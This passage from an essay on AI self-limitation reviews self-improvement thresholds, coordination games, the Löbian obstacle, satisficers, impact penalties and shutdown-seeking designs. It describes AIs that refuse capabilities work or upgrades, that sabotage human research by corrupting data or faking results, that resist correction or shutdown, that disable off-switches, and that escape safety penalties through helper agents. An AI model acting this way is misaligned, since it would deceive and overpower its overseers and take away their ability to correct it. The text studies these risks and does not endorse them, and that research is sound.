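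The last row is a problem for Salib, because his example is a paperclip maximiser. If only a smarter successor could reach other galaxies, a maximiser would accept one with about a four-in-a-million chance of being aligned. It would be more cautious if it might get there by itself. If it had a 10 per cent chance of making the nine million paperclips without a successor, staying as it is would be worth 900,000 paperclips, and the threshold for accepting a successor would rise to a 0.1 chance of alignment. The agents with most reason to refuse an upgrade are those that can already achieve nearly everything they want.

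Low-risk upgrades pass the test easily. If faster processors raised the value of staying from 40 to 50 and had a 98 per cent chance of leaving the goal unchanged, the expected value of upgrading would be 49. This agrees with the critics who thought that Salib's argument leaves many routes to greater capability open.

An agent might also get past the threshold by taking small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that the first human-level AIs might begin by building a slightly more capable successor that can still be trusted. Small steps help only if each one is much safer than a single large upgrade. Suppose the large upgrade has only a 0.3 chance of preserving the goal, making it worth 27, so the agent refuses it. If the agent could reach the same level in ten steps, each with an independent 0.95 chance of preserving the goal, all ten would succeed with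 a probability of about 0.6. The sequence would be worth 54, and the agent should begin. But if each step had only a 0.9 chance, the sequence would be worth about 31, and the agent should stay as it is.

The agent may do better to wait even when $p$ is above the threshold. If $p$ is 0.5, improving now is worth 45. If a year's research would raise $p$ to 0.8, and the delay would lose the agent 5, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 − 5 = 67. Salib's pause would then be sensible. But if there is an even chance that a rival would overtake the agent during that year and leave it with 10, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 10 = 38.5, so the agent should improve itself immediately.

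### Could AIs hold back together?

Because rivals lower the threshold so much, AIs that would each prefer to wait may still race. Salib's third claim is that AIs could avoid this more easily than humans could. They might read one another's code, and an AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could infer something about what the copy will do. There would also be few AIs able to improve themselves at first, and the first one would have no others to coordinate with.

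But humans would still be building stronger systems. Salib suggests that AIs might secretly stop them by corrupting data, planting bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results to mislead researchers. AIs would have an extra motive to do this because humans usually stop running old models when they have better ones.

Conitzer models the choice as a game between two companies or countries, each deciding whether to start a process of repeated self-improvement. Two AIs could face the same choice. Starting the process brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts it, and expected damage of $r$ to both players. Suppose first that the damage adds up, so two processes do twice as much harm as one. If $r$ is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players start, and each ends with 1 − 2 × 3/4 = −1/2 instead of the 0 each would get if neither started. If $r$ is 3/2, a player who starts loses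 more than it gains, so neither starts.

Conitzer then supposes that a second process adds no further danger, perhaps because such processes are either always fatal or never fatal. With $r$ at 3/2, the outcomes are:

| | Second player starts | Second player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First player starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| First player holds back | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Both players do best if both hold back, and neither then has a reason to change. But if one is going to start anyway, the other is better off starting too. Conitzer compares them to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if she lived there alone, but if her neighbour is lighting them anyway, she may as well enjoy some herself. He thinks the tenants would most plausibly both end up lighting candles out of habit, after years of using tiny ones that did no harm.

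The players could solve this second game just by reading each other's code, because a player who is sure the other will hold back wants to hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with the same assurance would still gain by starting, so each player would need a way to make its restraint depend on the other's. Salib suspects AI development resembles the second game. For AIs with different goals, though, the dangers probably do add up to some extent. An AI might lose everything to its own misaligned successor, or to a rival's successor that was perfectly aligned with the rival.

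*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* makes a similar case for refusal, partly addressed to future AIs. It argues that models working on AI research are helping a company build their replacements, not improving themselves, and that the company will try to give those replacements goals of its own choosing. Several replies give reasons to doubt that refusal would last. An AI might reason that another company's AI will go ahead anyway, or find it convenient to believe that its alignment methods work. Its developers could also train it to stop refusing. Another reply suggests that this training might fail, because an AI able to tell training from real use might learn to comply only in training.

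Another reply reports a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs, played by people, refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. This shows that Salib's reasoning occurs to people in that role, but it is weak evidence about what AIs would do.

Whether a stronger system gets built depends on how many AIs could build one, as well as on how cautious they are on average. If 20 AIs could each build one, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 would refuse is only about 12 per cent. Those that went ahead would tend to be AIs that cared little whether their successors shared their goals, and the strongest systems would then come from them. An agreement to refuse would therefore need some way of stopping AIs that didn't join.

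### When would a weaker successor be better?

So far, the danger of misalignment gives the agent a reason to stay as it is, but not to become weaker. In the original example, staying is worth 40, so choosing a weaker successor worth 25 would be a mistake even if that successor were certain to have the right goal.

A weaker successor also needs a goal, and an agent that can't find its real goal among its billions of parameters can't write that goal into a simple program. It could instead weaken itself by deleting parts of its own mind, but if it doesn't understand those parts, it might delete or distort the goal too. The most troubling part of Salib's argument is therefore a reason against almost any major change, whether it makes the agent more or less capable.

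The agent needs a further reason to favour a weaker successor, such as doubt about its own future. Suppose it keeps learning from experience, with an even chance that its goal will drift so far that its later work is worthless by its present standards. Continuing to do the work itself is then worth only 40 × 0.5 = 20. Suppose the agent also knows exactly what it wants and can write a simple, fixed program that it can check line by line and that is certain to produce 25. The agent should then hand over to that program.

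More generally, the simple program beats staying if the agent's chance of keeping its goal is below 25/40, or 0.625. It must also beat a stronger successor, which requires that the successor's chance of sharing the goal be below 25/90, or about 0.28. If the agent could instead prevent the drift directly, by not learning anything that might change its goal, and this reduced the value of staying from 40 to 35, it should stay and restrict its learning. It would still be limiting itself, but much less than by handing over to the simple program.

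A weaker successor could also be the best choice if the agent can't keep running. Suppose its owners will switch it off next month but will keep running whatever it has built. Building nothing is then worth 0 and building the simple program is worth 25, so the agent should build the simple program unless a stronger successor has at least a 0.28 chance of sharing its goal. An agent whose hardware is wearing out would face the same choice.

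### Trusting only what it can prove

An agent that insists on proof might also have a logical reason to prefer weaker successors. It can't check a smarter successor by working out everything the successor will do, because an agent that could do this would already be as smart. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, much as we can expect a chess program to win without knowing which moves it will play. The researchers Fallenstein and Soares called reasoning about a successor in this way *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee what minds much smarter than their own will do.

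In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action, such as building a successor, only when they can prove that it will achieve their goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the resulting sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one will achieve the goal.

Let $T_1$ be the proof system of the first agent, meaning the axioms and rules it reasons with, and $T_2$ that of its successor. The successor will act only on statements that it can prove in $T_2$. To approve the successor without checking each future action, the first agent has to prove, for every relevant statement $\varphi$, that

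$$\text{if } T_2 \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true.}$$

Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules out safely giving the successor the same proof system. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that if a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system proves it, then the system can prove the statement itself. It can therefore establish that its proofs are reliable only for statements it could prove anyway. If it could do this for every statement, including "0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

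The agent *can* prove that a suitably weaker system is trustworthy, but each successor approved this way reasons in a weaker system than the one before. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. For example, if system 0 is basic arithmetic, system 1 is basic arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever system 0 proves is true. System 2 adds the same assumption about system 1, and so on. An agent that reasons in system 3 can approve a successor that reasons in system 2, which can approve one that reasons in system 1. After three replacements, the current agent has only basic arithmetic and can approve only successors that reason in something weaker still.

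The obstacle also affects an agent that only wants to edit its own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that such an agent can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. A strict enough agent would therefore refuse to approve an exact copy of itself.

A successor with a weaker proof system isn't necessarily less capable. Running a paperclip factory takes very little advanced logic, so the successor might still think faster, know more and make more paperclips. It would largely lose the ability to prove that other reasoners can be trusted. That could be serious in the long run, because eventually no agent could approve a useful successor.

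The agent chooses weaker logic because its approval rule forbids the alternatives, not because it expects better results. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents don't maximise utility. An agent that did would weigh the small risk that its own proof system is unsound against everything it could gain from a successor that shared that system, and would often accept the risk.

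Later work suggests several ways to avoid this problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency* cites two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power ever falls below a level set at the start. The decline is therefore avoidable, at least in principle. The paper's own solution lets the second agent think but not act, so the first agent still controls what happens. For an agent that edits itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, which would give up some of its power to change itself in order to avoid weaker logic.

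*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. These logics assume that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything the logic can prove. If the agent can also form sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions lead to Löb's theorem, which contradicts the logics' other assumptions about knowledge and belief. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this problem and still give a plausible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

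An agent could also stop demanding proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that makes estimates and revises them when it sees new arguments. If it learns that a good argument for a conclusion exists, it can become more confident in that conclusion before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to this kind of self-trust, though the paper claims only that such trust is plausible. Modern AI systems are closer to this model, since they learn from data and don't prove theorems before acting.

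An agent that relies on estimates can approve a successor whose logic is as strong as its own, but it has to accept some chance of error each time. If each replacement has an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survives 100 replacements is about 37 per cent. That is below the 44 per cent threshold in the original example, so an agent that had to commit to all 100 at the outset should refuse.

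## Can designers give an AI a lasting reason to stay limited?

Expensive storage, nervous rivals and unreliable successors can all give an agent a reason to limit itself, but each of these reasons disappears when the circumstances change. Designers who want an AI to stay limited in all circumstances could try building the reason into its goal. The standard argument for capability assumes that an agent doesn't care how capable it is, but designers could choose a goal that makes it care.

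### Goals about the agent and goals about the world

Some goals are about the agent that has them. For example, an AI might want to remain ignorant of chemistry, to be shut down, or to have little influence over events. It could then have a reason to refuse even an upgrade with no other drawbacks, because becoming more capable would conflict with its goal.

Other goals concern only the world but leave little use for more capability. Like Gallow's agent delivering milk, an AI that has to bend 1,000 paperclips by five o'clock may have no time for an upgrade. But it would still accept an instant upgrade that made it more likely to finish in time.

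The deadline matters more than the small number of paperclips. Without a deadline, the AI might behave like Bostrom's agent, which keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Goldstein and Robinson call this *entrenchment* in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). It can happen if the AI maximises expected utility, is never completely certain of any fact about the world, and values nothing except reaching its goal. A deadline can stop this, since nothing the AI does after five o'clock affects whether it finished by five. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI unsure of the time might still entrench.

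A goal about the agent itself may not limit its successors. The AI that wants to remain ignorant of chemistry could build a second AI that is an expert chemist and let it run the laboratory. The first AI would still know no chemistry, so it would have achieved its goal.

### Removing the incentive to improve

Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* argues that the first very advanced AIs should probably not improve themselves as fast as they can, because large jumps in capability could make them much harder to align. The simplest precaution is a rule against self-improvement, but it leaves the AI with all its usual reasons to improve. According to the article, the AI would therefore probably search for ways around the rule, such as the proxy agents Omohundro described.

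The designers would then have to think of every workaround before the AI did. The AI would also contain a limit that it would remove if it could choose its own code. According to Arbital, such an AI fails the "Omni Test", which asks whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful.

The Arbital entry therefore recommends that designers *avert* the incentive, so that the AI has no reason to improve itself or look for loopholes. It presents this as a problem to solve and doesn't offer a design. Several designs from other work in the field might help.

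### An agent that settles for enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough, without looking for the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, which it meets once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. If its target were 9 million paperclips and it expected to make 12 million, it could give up a skill worth 2 million paperclips and still meet the target. Unlike a maximiser, it would have no reason to avoid this loss, but it would have no reason to seek it either.

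Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser is in charge}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer is in charge}]$$

If the target is hard to reach and the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach it. He allows an exception where others punish the agent for being a maximiser.

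Armstrong's post includes an example from a reader called BruceyB. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 expected paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 to get 10, and could expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the game starts.

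Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could plan to refuse the 9 and then keep to the plan, but she would then play exactly as a maximiser would.

Other readers objected to Armstrong's definition. A designer could instead build an agent that maximises the number of paperclips *up to nine* and places no value on a tenth. This agent would expect 8.5 from the game whether it took the 9 or the 10, so it would gain nothing by rewriting itself. It would also be more cautious about long shots than Armstrong's satisficer, which would accept a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips because the expected number is ten. The capped agent would place almost no value on that gamble. However, it is still a maximiser, and it could entrench itself by endlessly recounting its nine paperclips.

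### Which successors would a satisficer accept?

Sally rewrites herself because nothing else reaches her target. A satisficer with an easier target might become a maximiser without needing to. Suppose its target is 9 million expected paperclips and it can choose from three successors:

| Successor | Expected paperclips | Would a satisficer accept it? | Would a maximiser choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
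| A weaker satisficer | 9 million | Yes | No |
| An equally capable satisficer | 12 million | Yes | No |
| A maximiser | 40 million | Yes | Yes |

The satisficer's rule permits all three and doesn't rank them. Satisficing therefore isn't reflectively stable in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires a satisficer to build *only* other satisficers.

Over many replacements, this indifference could leave a maximiser in charge. Suppose that each satisficer has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a maximiser as its successor. After 20 replacements, the chance that a satisficer is still in charge is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. A maximiser that could expect 40 million paperclips wouldn't hand over to a design that settles for 12 million, so the change doesn't reverse. A harder target would speed this up. If the satisficer needed 30 million paperclips, it could accept only the maximiser as its successor.

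A designer could add a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the acceptable successor that uses the least computing power. If the weaker satisficer used the least, the agent would have a reason to prefer it. But in other situations, the smallest program that meets the target might be one that makes paperclips as fast as it can and never stops. One of Armstrong's readers warns that building a maximising helper to gather resources may often be a simple and effective option for a satisficer, and that the helper may carry on after the satisficer has met its target.

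Designers could also have an AI aim for an exact amount. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* studies algorithms whose simplest goal is to make the expected value of some variable *equal* to a target. With a target of 9 million paperclips, such an agent would reject a maximiser that would make 40 million. However, it could still meet the target on average by switching on the maximiser with a probability of 22.5 per cent and otherwise making nothing, since 0.225 × 40 million is 9 million. The designer would therefore also have to limit how far the result could stray from the average.

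A reply under Armstrong's post describes a satisficer that would limit itself. Once this AI's expected result reaches the target, it must never let that expectation fall below the target again. It can guarantee this by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it then can't learn anything that would lower its expectation. Its goal is partly about its own beliefs, so staying ignorant helps it meet the goal even if someone is stealing the paperclips.

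### Making an agent pay for power

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a general definition of "low impact", so that even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal wouldn't change the world very much. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, is a more precise version of this idea from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. In situation $s$, the agent's reward for action $a$ becomes

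$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's ordinary reward and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the score the agent could achieve on the $i$-th extra goal if it took action $a$ and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The designer sets $\lambda$, which determines how severe the penalty is.

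Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, there are two extra goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. A general upgrade would let it score 15 on each. The total change is 10, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5, and the agent should refuse the upgrade unless the upgrade adds more than 0.5 to its ordinary reward. A narrow improvement that raised only one score, from 10 to 11, would have a penalty of only 0.05. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner gives this difference as a reason to expect the method to discourage general self-improvement much more than small adjustments for the task at hand.

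An agent that halved its own abilities would score 5 on each extra goal and would also receive a penalty of 0.5. AUP therefore gives the agent a reason to stay about as capable as it is, not to become weaker. Turner and colleagues designed it this way because they want an agent to accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. If the method penalised only losses, an agent that expected people to switch it off could stop them without penalty, because staying on doesn't reduce its abilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting $\lambda$ while the agent runs, to limit how often bad outcomes happen in the long term.

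Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using extra goals generated at random. In one, the agent could reach its destination only by disabling an off-switch within two steps. An ordinary learning agent and a version of AUP that penalised only losses both disabled the switch. The full AUP agent left the switch alone and avoided the unwanted side effects in the other four worlds.

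A version that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch unless the penalty was so severe that the agent never completed its ordinary tasks. Suppose one extra goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, with each later step worth 0.4 per cent less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, while doing nothing is worth 249 because the calculation assumes the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1 point, although the real choice is between staying on and being shut down.

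Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports similar caution in more complex environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce elaborate patterns. But the agents in the grid worlds could only move and push things. They couldn't make themselves smarter or build another agent, so those tests didn't show how the penalty would affect either choice.

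### When another machine holds the power

The AUP penalty measures what *the agent* could do. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong shows how an agent might avoid it by building a second agent. In his example, a robot's goal is for any robot to reach a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. It builds a second robot from parts it finds, programs it to stand still for two turns and then act without restriction, and switches it on. This doesn't change how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so it incurs no penalty. From then on, the first robot does nothing, which is never penalized under this version of the rule, while the second robot is free to act.

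The designers could try to include the second robot's abilities in the penalty, but they would have to define in advance what counts as an agent. Armstrong compares a boulder rolling straight ahead to a robot with a fixed program to do the same. Neither can turn towards the red button, the boulder because of its momentum and the robot because of its program, and it is hard to say why the rule should cover only one of them.

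Another version of the penalty compares the world with how it would have been had the agent never acted. Under this version, the robot does better by giving up control of its helper, because an obedient helper would add to the robot's measured power. Penalties for *losing* power are harder to avoid. If the robot gave its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it would be penalised for immobilising itself. So in these examples the rule is better at stopping an agent from crippling itself than from releasing a powerful helper, which is nearly the opposite of what the designers want.

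Armstrong's examples are very simple, and he acknowledges that a large set of extra goals would put many more constraints on the helper. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent could satisfy them, or at least reduce its penalty, but he hasn't shown how difficult this would be in a realistic setting.

The robot can use the same trick without a helper. If it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can go past the red button without incurring the penalty, because it could no longer reach the button from there. This is real self-limitation, since the robot gives up an ability in order to achieve its goal. But it does so to get around a safety measure and take a route that the penalty would otherwise have discouraged.

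Rewording the rule doesn't easily solve the problem. Suppose an AI's goal is that *no machine anywhere* should become very powerful. A successor could share this goal without conflict, but the goal would give both a reason to stop people from building powerful machines, which might require a lot of power. A designer could instead forbid the AI to *cause* any increase in power. But most useful work makes someone better able to do something, so the AI might refuse even to repair a generator.

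### An AI that wants to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. People would make shutdown hard to reach and offer it in exchange for useful work. This makes limitation more attractive than satisficing or AUP does, because the AI's reward for finishing its work is to lose all its abilities.

Giving an AI the goal of shutting down also removes one cause of entrenchment. An AI with the goal of making 1,000 paperclips can keep checking them after it has made them, but it can't check anything once it has shut down. An AI is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has shut down. Goldstein and Robinson support this with Descartes's argument that anything that thinks can be certain it exists.

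Until it is shut down, though, the AI may want to be more capable. If it learned to hack, for instance, it might reach the off-switch without doing any work. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such skills are useful for most other goals too, and that this AI would use them only to shut itself down.

They also consider an AI that expects to get only one attempt at shutdown, and so might disempower humanity first to improve its chances. They think it would usually be safer for the AI to try immediately, because people might block its shutdown if it attacked them. Suppose an immediate attempt has a 95 per cent chance of success. Disempowering people first would raise this to 99 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they would defeat the AI and permanently prevent its shutdown. Its overall chance would then be 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, so it would do better to try immediately.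 If people had only a 2 per cent chance of defeating it, its overall chance would be about 97 per cent, and it would do better to attack first. The argument is therefore least reassuring about the most powerful AIs, which people are least likely to defeat.

A less powerful AI might try to get itself switched off by being unpleasant. In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, people ask an AI for cute pictures of animals and it produces disturbing ones instead. They suggest responding to bad behaviour with a *slow* shutdown, which would leave the AI with just enough computing power to stay on but too little to speed up the process. Doing the work might then be the quicker way for the AI to get switched off.

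Training might also produce a goal that differs slightly from the intended one but has very different results. An AI that wanted to be shut down as many times as possible would have a reason to make sure people kept turning it back on. One that believed it was identical to all its copies might try to destroy the world to be sure none survived. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and so avoids shutting down in order to keep taking them.

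Successors are a problem for this design too. Suppose people promise to shut an AI down once it has made a million paperclips. It could do the job alone in 100 days, or build a paperclip maximiser to help and finish in ten. Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI to worry about losing control of its helper, just as people worry about losing control of AI, and so to build a helper that also wants to be shut down. But the AI needs the helper to behave only until the tenth day, and has no reason to care what the helper does after the AI itself has been shut down.

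In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) worries that an AI might even release other powerful AIs to make sure its own shutdown had worked. He suggests combining the shutdown goal with methods that discourage an AI from changing the world, so that it presses the button and does nothing else. Those methods would also need to cover any systems the AI builds. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) considers counting a shutdown as safe only if the AI leaves no remote subagents behind, but notes that it may be hard to tell whether the AI has created any.

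A designer might prefer an AI that neither seeks shutdown nor resists it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that this is difficult. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. If an agent is exactly indifferent between staying on and shutting down, a small improvement in what it could achieve by staying on may be enough to make it resist.

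### Would a trained AI test its limits?

These difficulties matter most for an AI that searches widely for ways to achieve a goal. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger (2019) questions whether AIs tend to search this way as they grow more intelligent. He considers a program that learns to classify data, such as photographs. If its only goal were a high accuracy score, it would do well to replace the test data with examples from a single category. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they have the chance. He suspects that an imperfectly rational agent will sometimes try to become more rational, but that there may be limits it won't get past by improving itself.

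If he is right, designers could build in limitations that an AI would never try to remove, such as caring only about the immediate future or having a flawed picture of the world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that people who expect AIs to resist shutdown need to defend their assumptions further. If AIs wouldn't resist, designers might be making them less useful for little benefit.

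An AI can also overcome a limitation without meaning to. One reply to Krueger recalls a simulated robot whose memory was wiped at regular intervals. The robot learned to store information in the position of its arms. Another reply describes a hypothetical agent that is rational except that its makers have permanently fixed in it the belief that 51 is a prime number, although 51 is 3 × 17. When this agent writes a successor, it has no reason to fix the belief in place, because it thinks any good reasoner will find out that 51 is prime. The successor can then discover the mistake.

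Some arguments suggest that agents would deliberately move towards maximising. *Why Not Subagents?* considers a system with incomplete preferences, meaning it has no settled ranking of some of its options. The system can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it commits to a fuller ranking or rewrites itself to have one. The post presents this as a core idea that still needs rigorous treatment. A causal decision theorist that builds a successor with a different decision rule is a similar case.

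Krueger's classifier is also an easy case for his view, because it doesn't have to plan or act. A reply to his post points out that even if one kind of AI never becomes goal-directed, somebody may use the same technology to build an agent that does. It adds that we should take the possibility seriously even if its probability is only 1 per cent.

An AI that doesn't pursue goals single-mindedly might not pursue shutdown that way either. Conitzer notes that a language model's output depends on more than its instructions. He imagines telling an AI to shut down quickly and to work on a second task only if it can't shut down. If its training had taught it to complete every objective, it might delay shutdown to finish the second task, possibly making major changes to the world along the way.

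## What happens when imperfect agents modify themselves?

An AI that pursues its goals imperfectly may also modify itself imperfectly. The agents in most of the earlier examples knew what each change would do, and gave up capability only when they expected to benefit. Real agents make mistakes, and a mistake in an agent's own code can affect every later decision. An agent can make the same mistakes when deciding whether to limit itself, although losing capability by accident doesn't count as self-limitation.

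### Three ways to judge a change

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent's attitude to changing itself depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future, and which policy it expects to be in charge. Their *realistic* agent gives each option the score

$$Q(a,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}} + \gamma\,V^{\pi'}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action in the world, and $\pi'$ is the policy it installs for the next step. The agent uses its present utility function to score both the next step, $u_{\text{now}}$, and everything it expects afterwards under $\pi'$, $V^{\pi'}$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later utility count for less.

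An *ignorant* agent uses the same formula but expects its current policy to keep choosing its actions, even if it installs a different one. A *hedonistic* agent, such as the chess program that gives itself a perfect score, judges the future by the utility function it will have then.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser expects to make 50 million paperclips if it leaves its code alone. One available patch would make its utility function return 100 million whatever happened, after which it would stop working. Another patch is faulty and would erase most of its planning code, cutting its output to 20 million. The three kinds of agent would score these options as follows, in millions:

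| Agent | No change | Patch that fixes the score at 100 | Faulty patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The hedonistic agent sets its own score and stops making paperclips. The ignorant agent is indifferent between the patches, so it might install either one. Only the realistic agent is sure to leave its code unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They suppose that the realistic agent starts out choosing optimally but installs a policy that will later make a worse choice in some situation it might reach. The agent could have scored higher by keeping its old policy, so installing the new one wasn't optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The proof doesn't cover situations the agent will never reach, where the new policy might behave badly.

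"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless to an agent's original goal if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. If designers give such an agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct that goal.

A realistic agent may also remove abilities that its designers gave it for good reason. Designers often make a learning program try random actions now and then, so that it can discover options it has wrongly dismissed. These experiments typically lower the utility the program expects, so Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop making them. Suppose the maximiser buys every hundredth load of wire from a random supplier, but is wrongly certain that its usual supplier is the cheapest. It expects to gain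 by cancelling the random orders, but it will then never find out that it was wrong. This is self-limitation, since the maximiser gives up a way of learning in order to make more paperclips, but the decision rests on its false belief about the supplier.

### How small mistakes grow

The realistic agent in that proof always chooses the best available option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies what happens if the agent chooses slightly less well. Its *ε-optimiser* picks an option whose expected utility is at most ε below the best.

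Suppose an agent can gain up to 1 unit of utility at each step, and its discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The most it can expect in total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. It accepts any option within 0.01 of the best. One possible successor would work perfectly for 66 steps and do nothing useful after that. Choosing it would lose the agent everything it could have gained from step 67 on, which is worth 10 at that step. But at the first step, the agent discounts this loss 66 times, to $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or about 0.0096. The loss is within its margin of error, so it may install the successor.

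The general result follows from the same reasoning. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step, and an ε-optimiser can accept it only if this is no more than ε. The agent also can't lose more than the maximum total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Its expected loss at step $t$ is therefore at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

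In the example, this limit is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.07 at step 20 and about 1.7 at step 50. It reaches the ceiling of 10 at step 67. If the agent couldn't modify itself and chose afresh at each step with the same margin of error, its limit would stay at 0.01.

Tětek and colleagues find that errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. They consider agents that always choose the best option according to their own picture of the world, but whose picture is slightly wrong. With $\gamma$ still at 0.9, their formulas give these limits on the loss:

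| Error | Step 1 | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 below the best | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

An error of 0.01 means something different in each case, so the starting losses aren't directly comparable, but only the loss from imperfect choices grows when the agent can modify itself. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs will reject any successor that looks worse according to those beliefs, so modifying itself doesn't add to its errors. The same is true of an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

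All these figures are worst-case losses, not estimates of what a typical agent would lose. To lose that much, an agent has to choose nearly the most harmful successor that its margin of error allows, and an agent whose errors were random might rarely do so. In the model, the agent can also change itself in any way at any time, and nobody repairs it.

The reason the agent discounts the future also matters. If it really cares that much less about later steps, it never loses more than 0.01 by the standards it had at the start. The growing loss is a problem if the designers care as much about step 67 as about step 1, and had the agent discount the future only to make its calculations manageable. Discounting less heavily slows the growth. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and the same margin of error, a total loss would not be possible until step 918.

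A more basic limitation is that the agent starts out nearly perfect. It can gain at most 0.01 by changing itself, and it could lose everything. Real agents have much more room for improvement, but we can learn less about them from the result. If an agent's choices in the original example could be as much as 5 below the best, the limit on its loss would reach the ceiling by step 8, and the formula would guarantee almost nothing.

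Tětek and colleagues also prove that if the original policy is still within ε of the best in the agent's present situation, going back to it loses at most ε and may gain much more. As a safeguard, an agent could therefore save its original code and restore it at regular intervals. Something other than the agent's latest version would have to control this process, since that version might have gone wrong.

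### When a larger mind learns less

An upgrade can backfire even if it does exactly what the agent intended. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can expand the range of patterns they can represent. One example is a program that sorts points on a line into two classes using a polynomial, a formula built from powers of $x$. The program can add a higher power whenever this improves its results on the evidence it has.

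Each additional power lets the program fit a more complicated pattern. But with powers up to $x^9$, it can match *any* labelling of ten different points, even a random one. A perfect score on ten points would then be no evidence of how well it will classify the next one.

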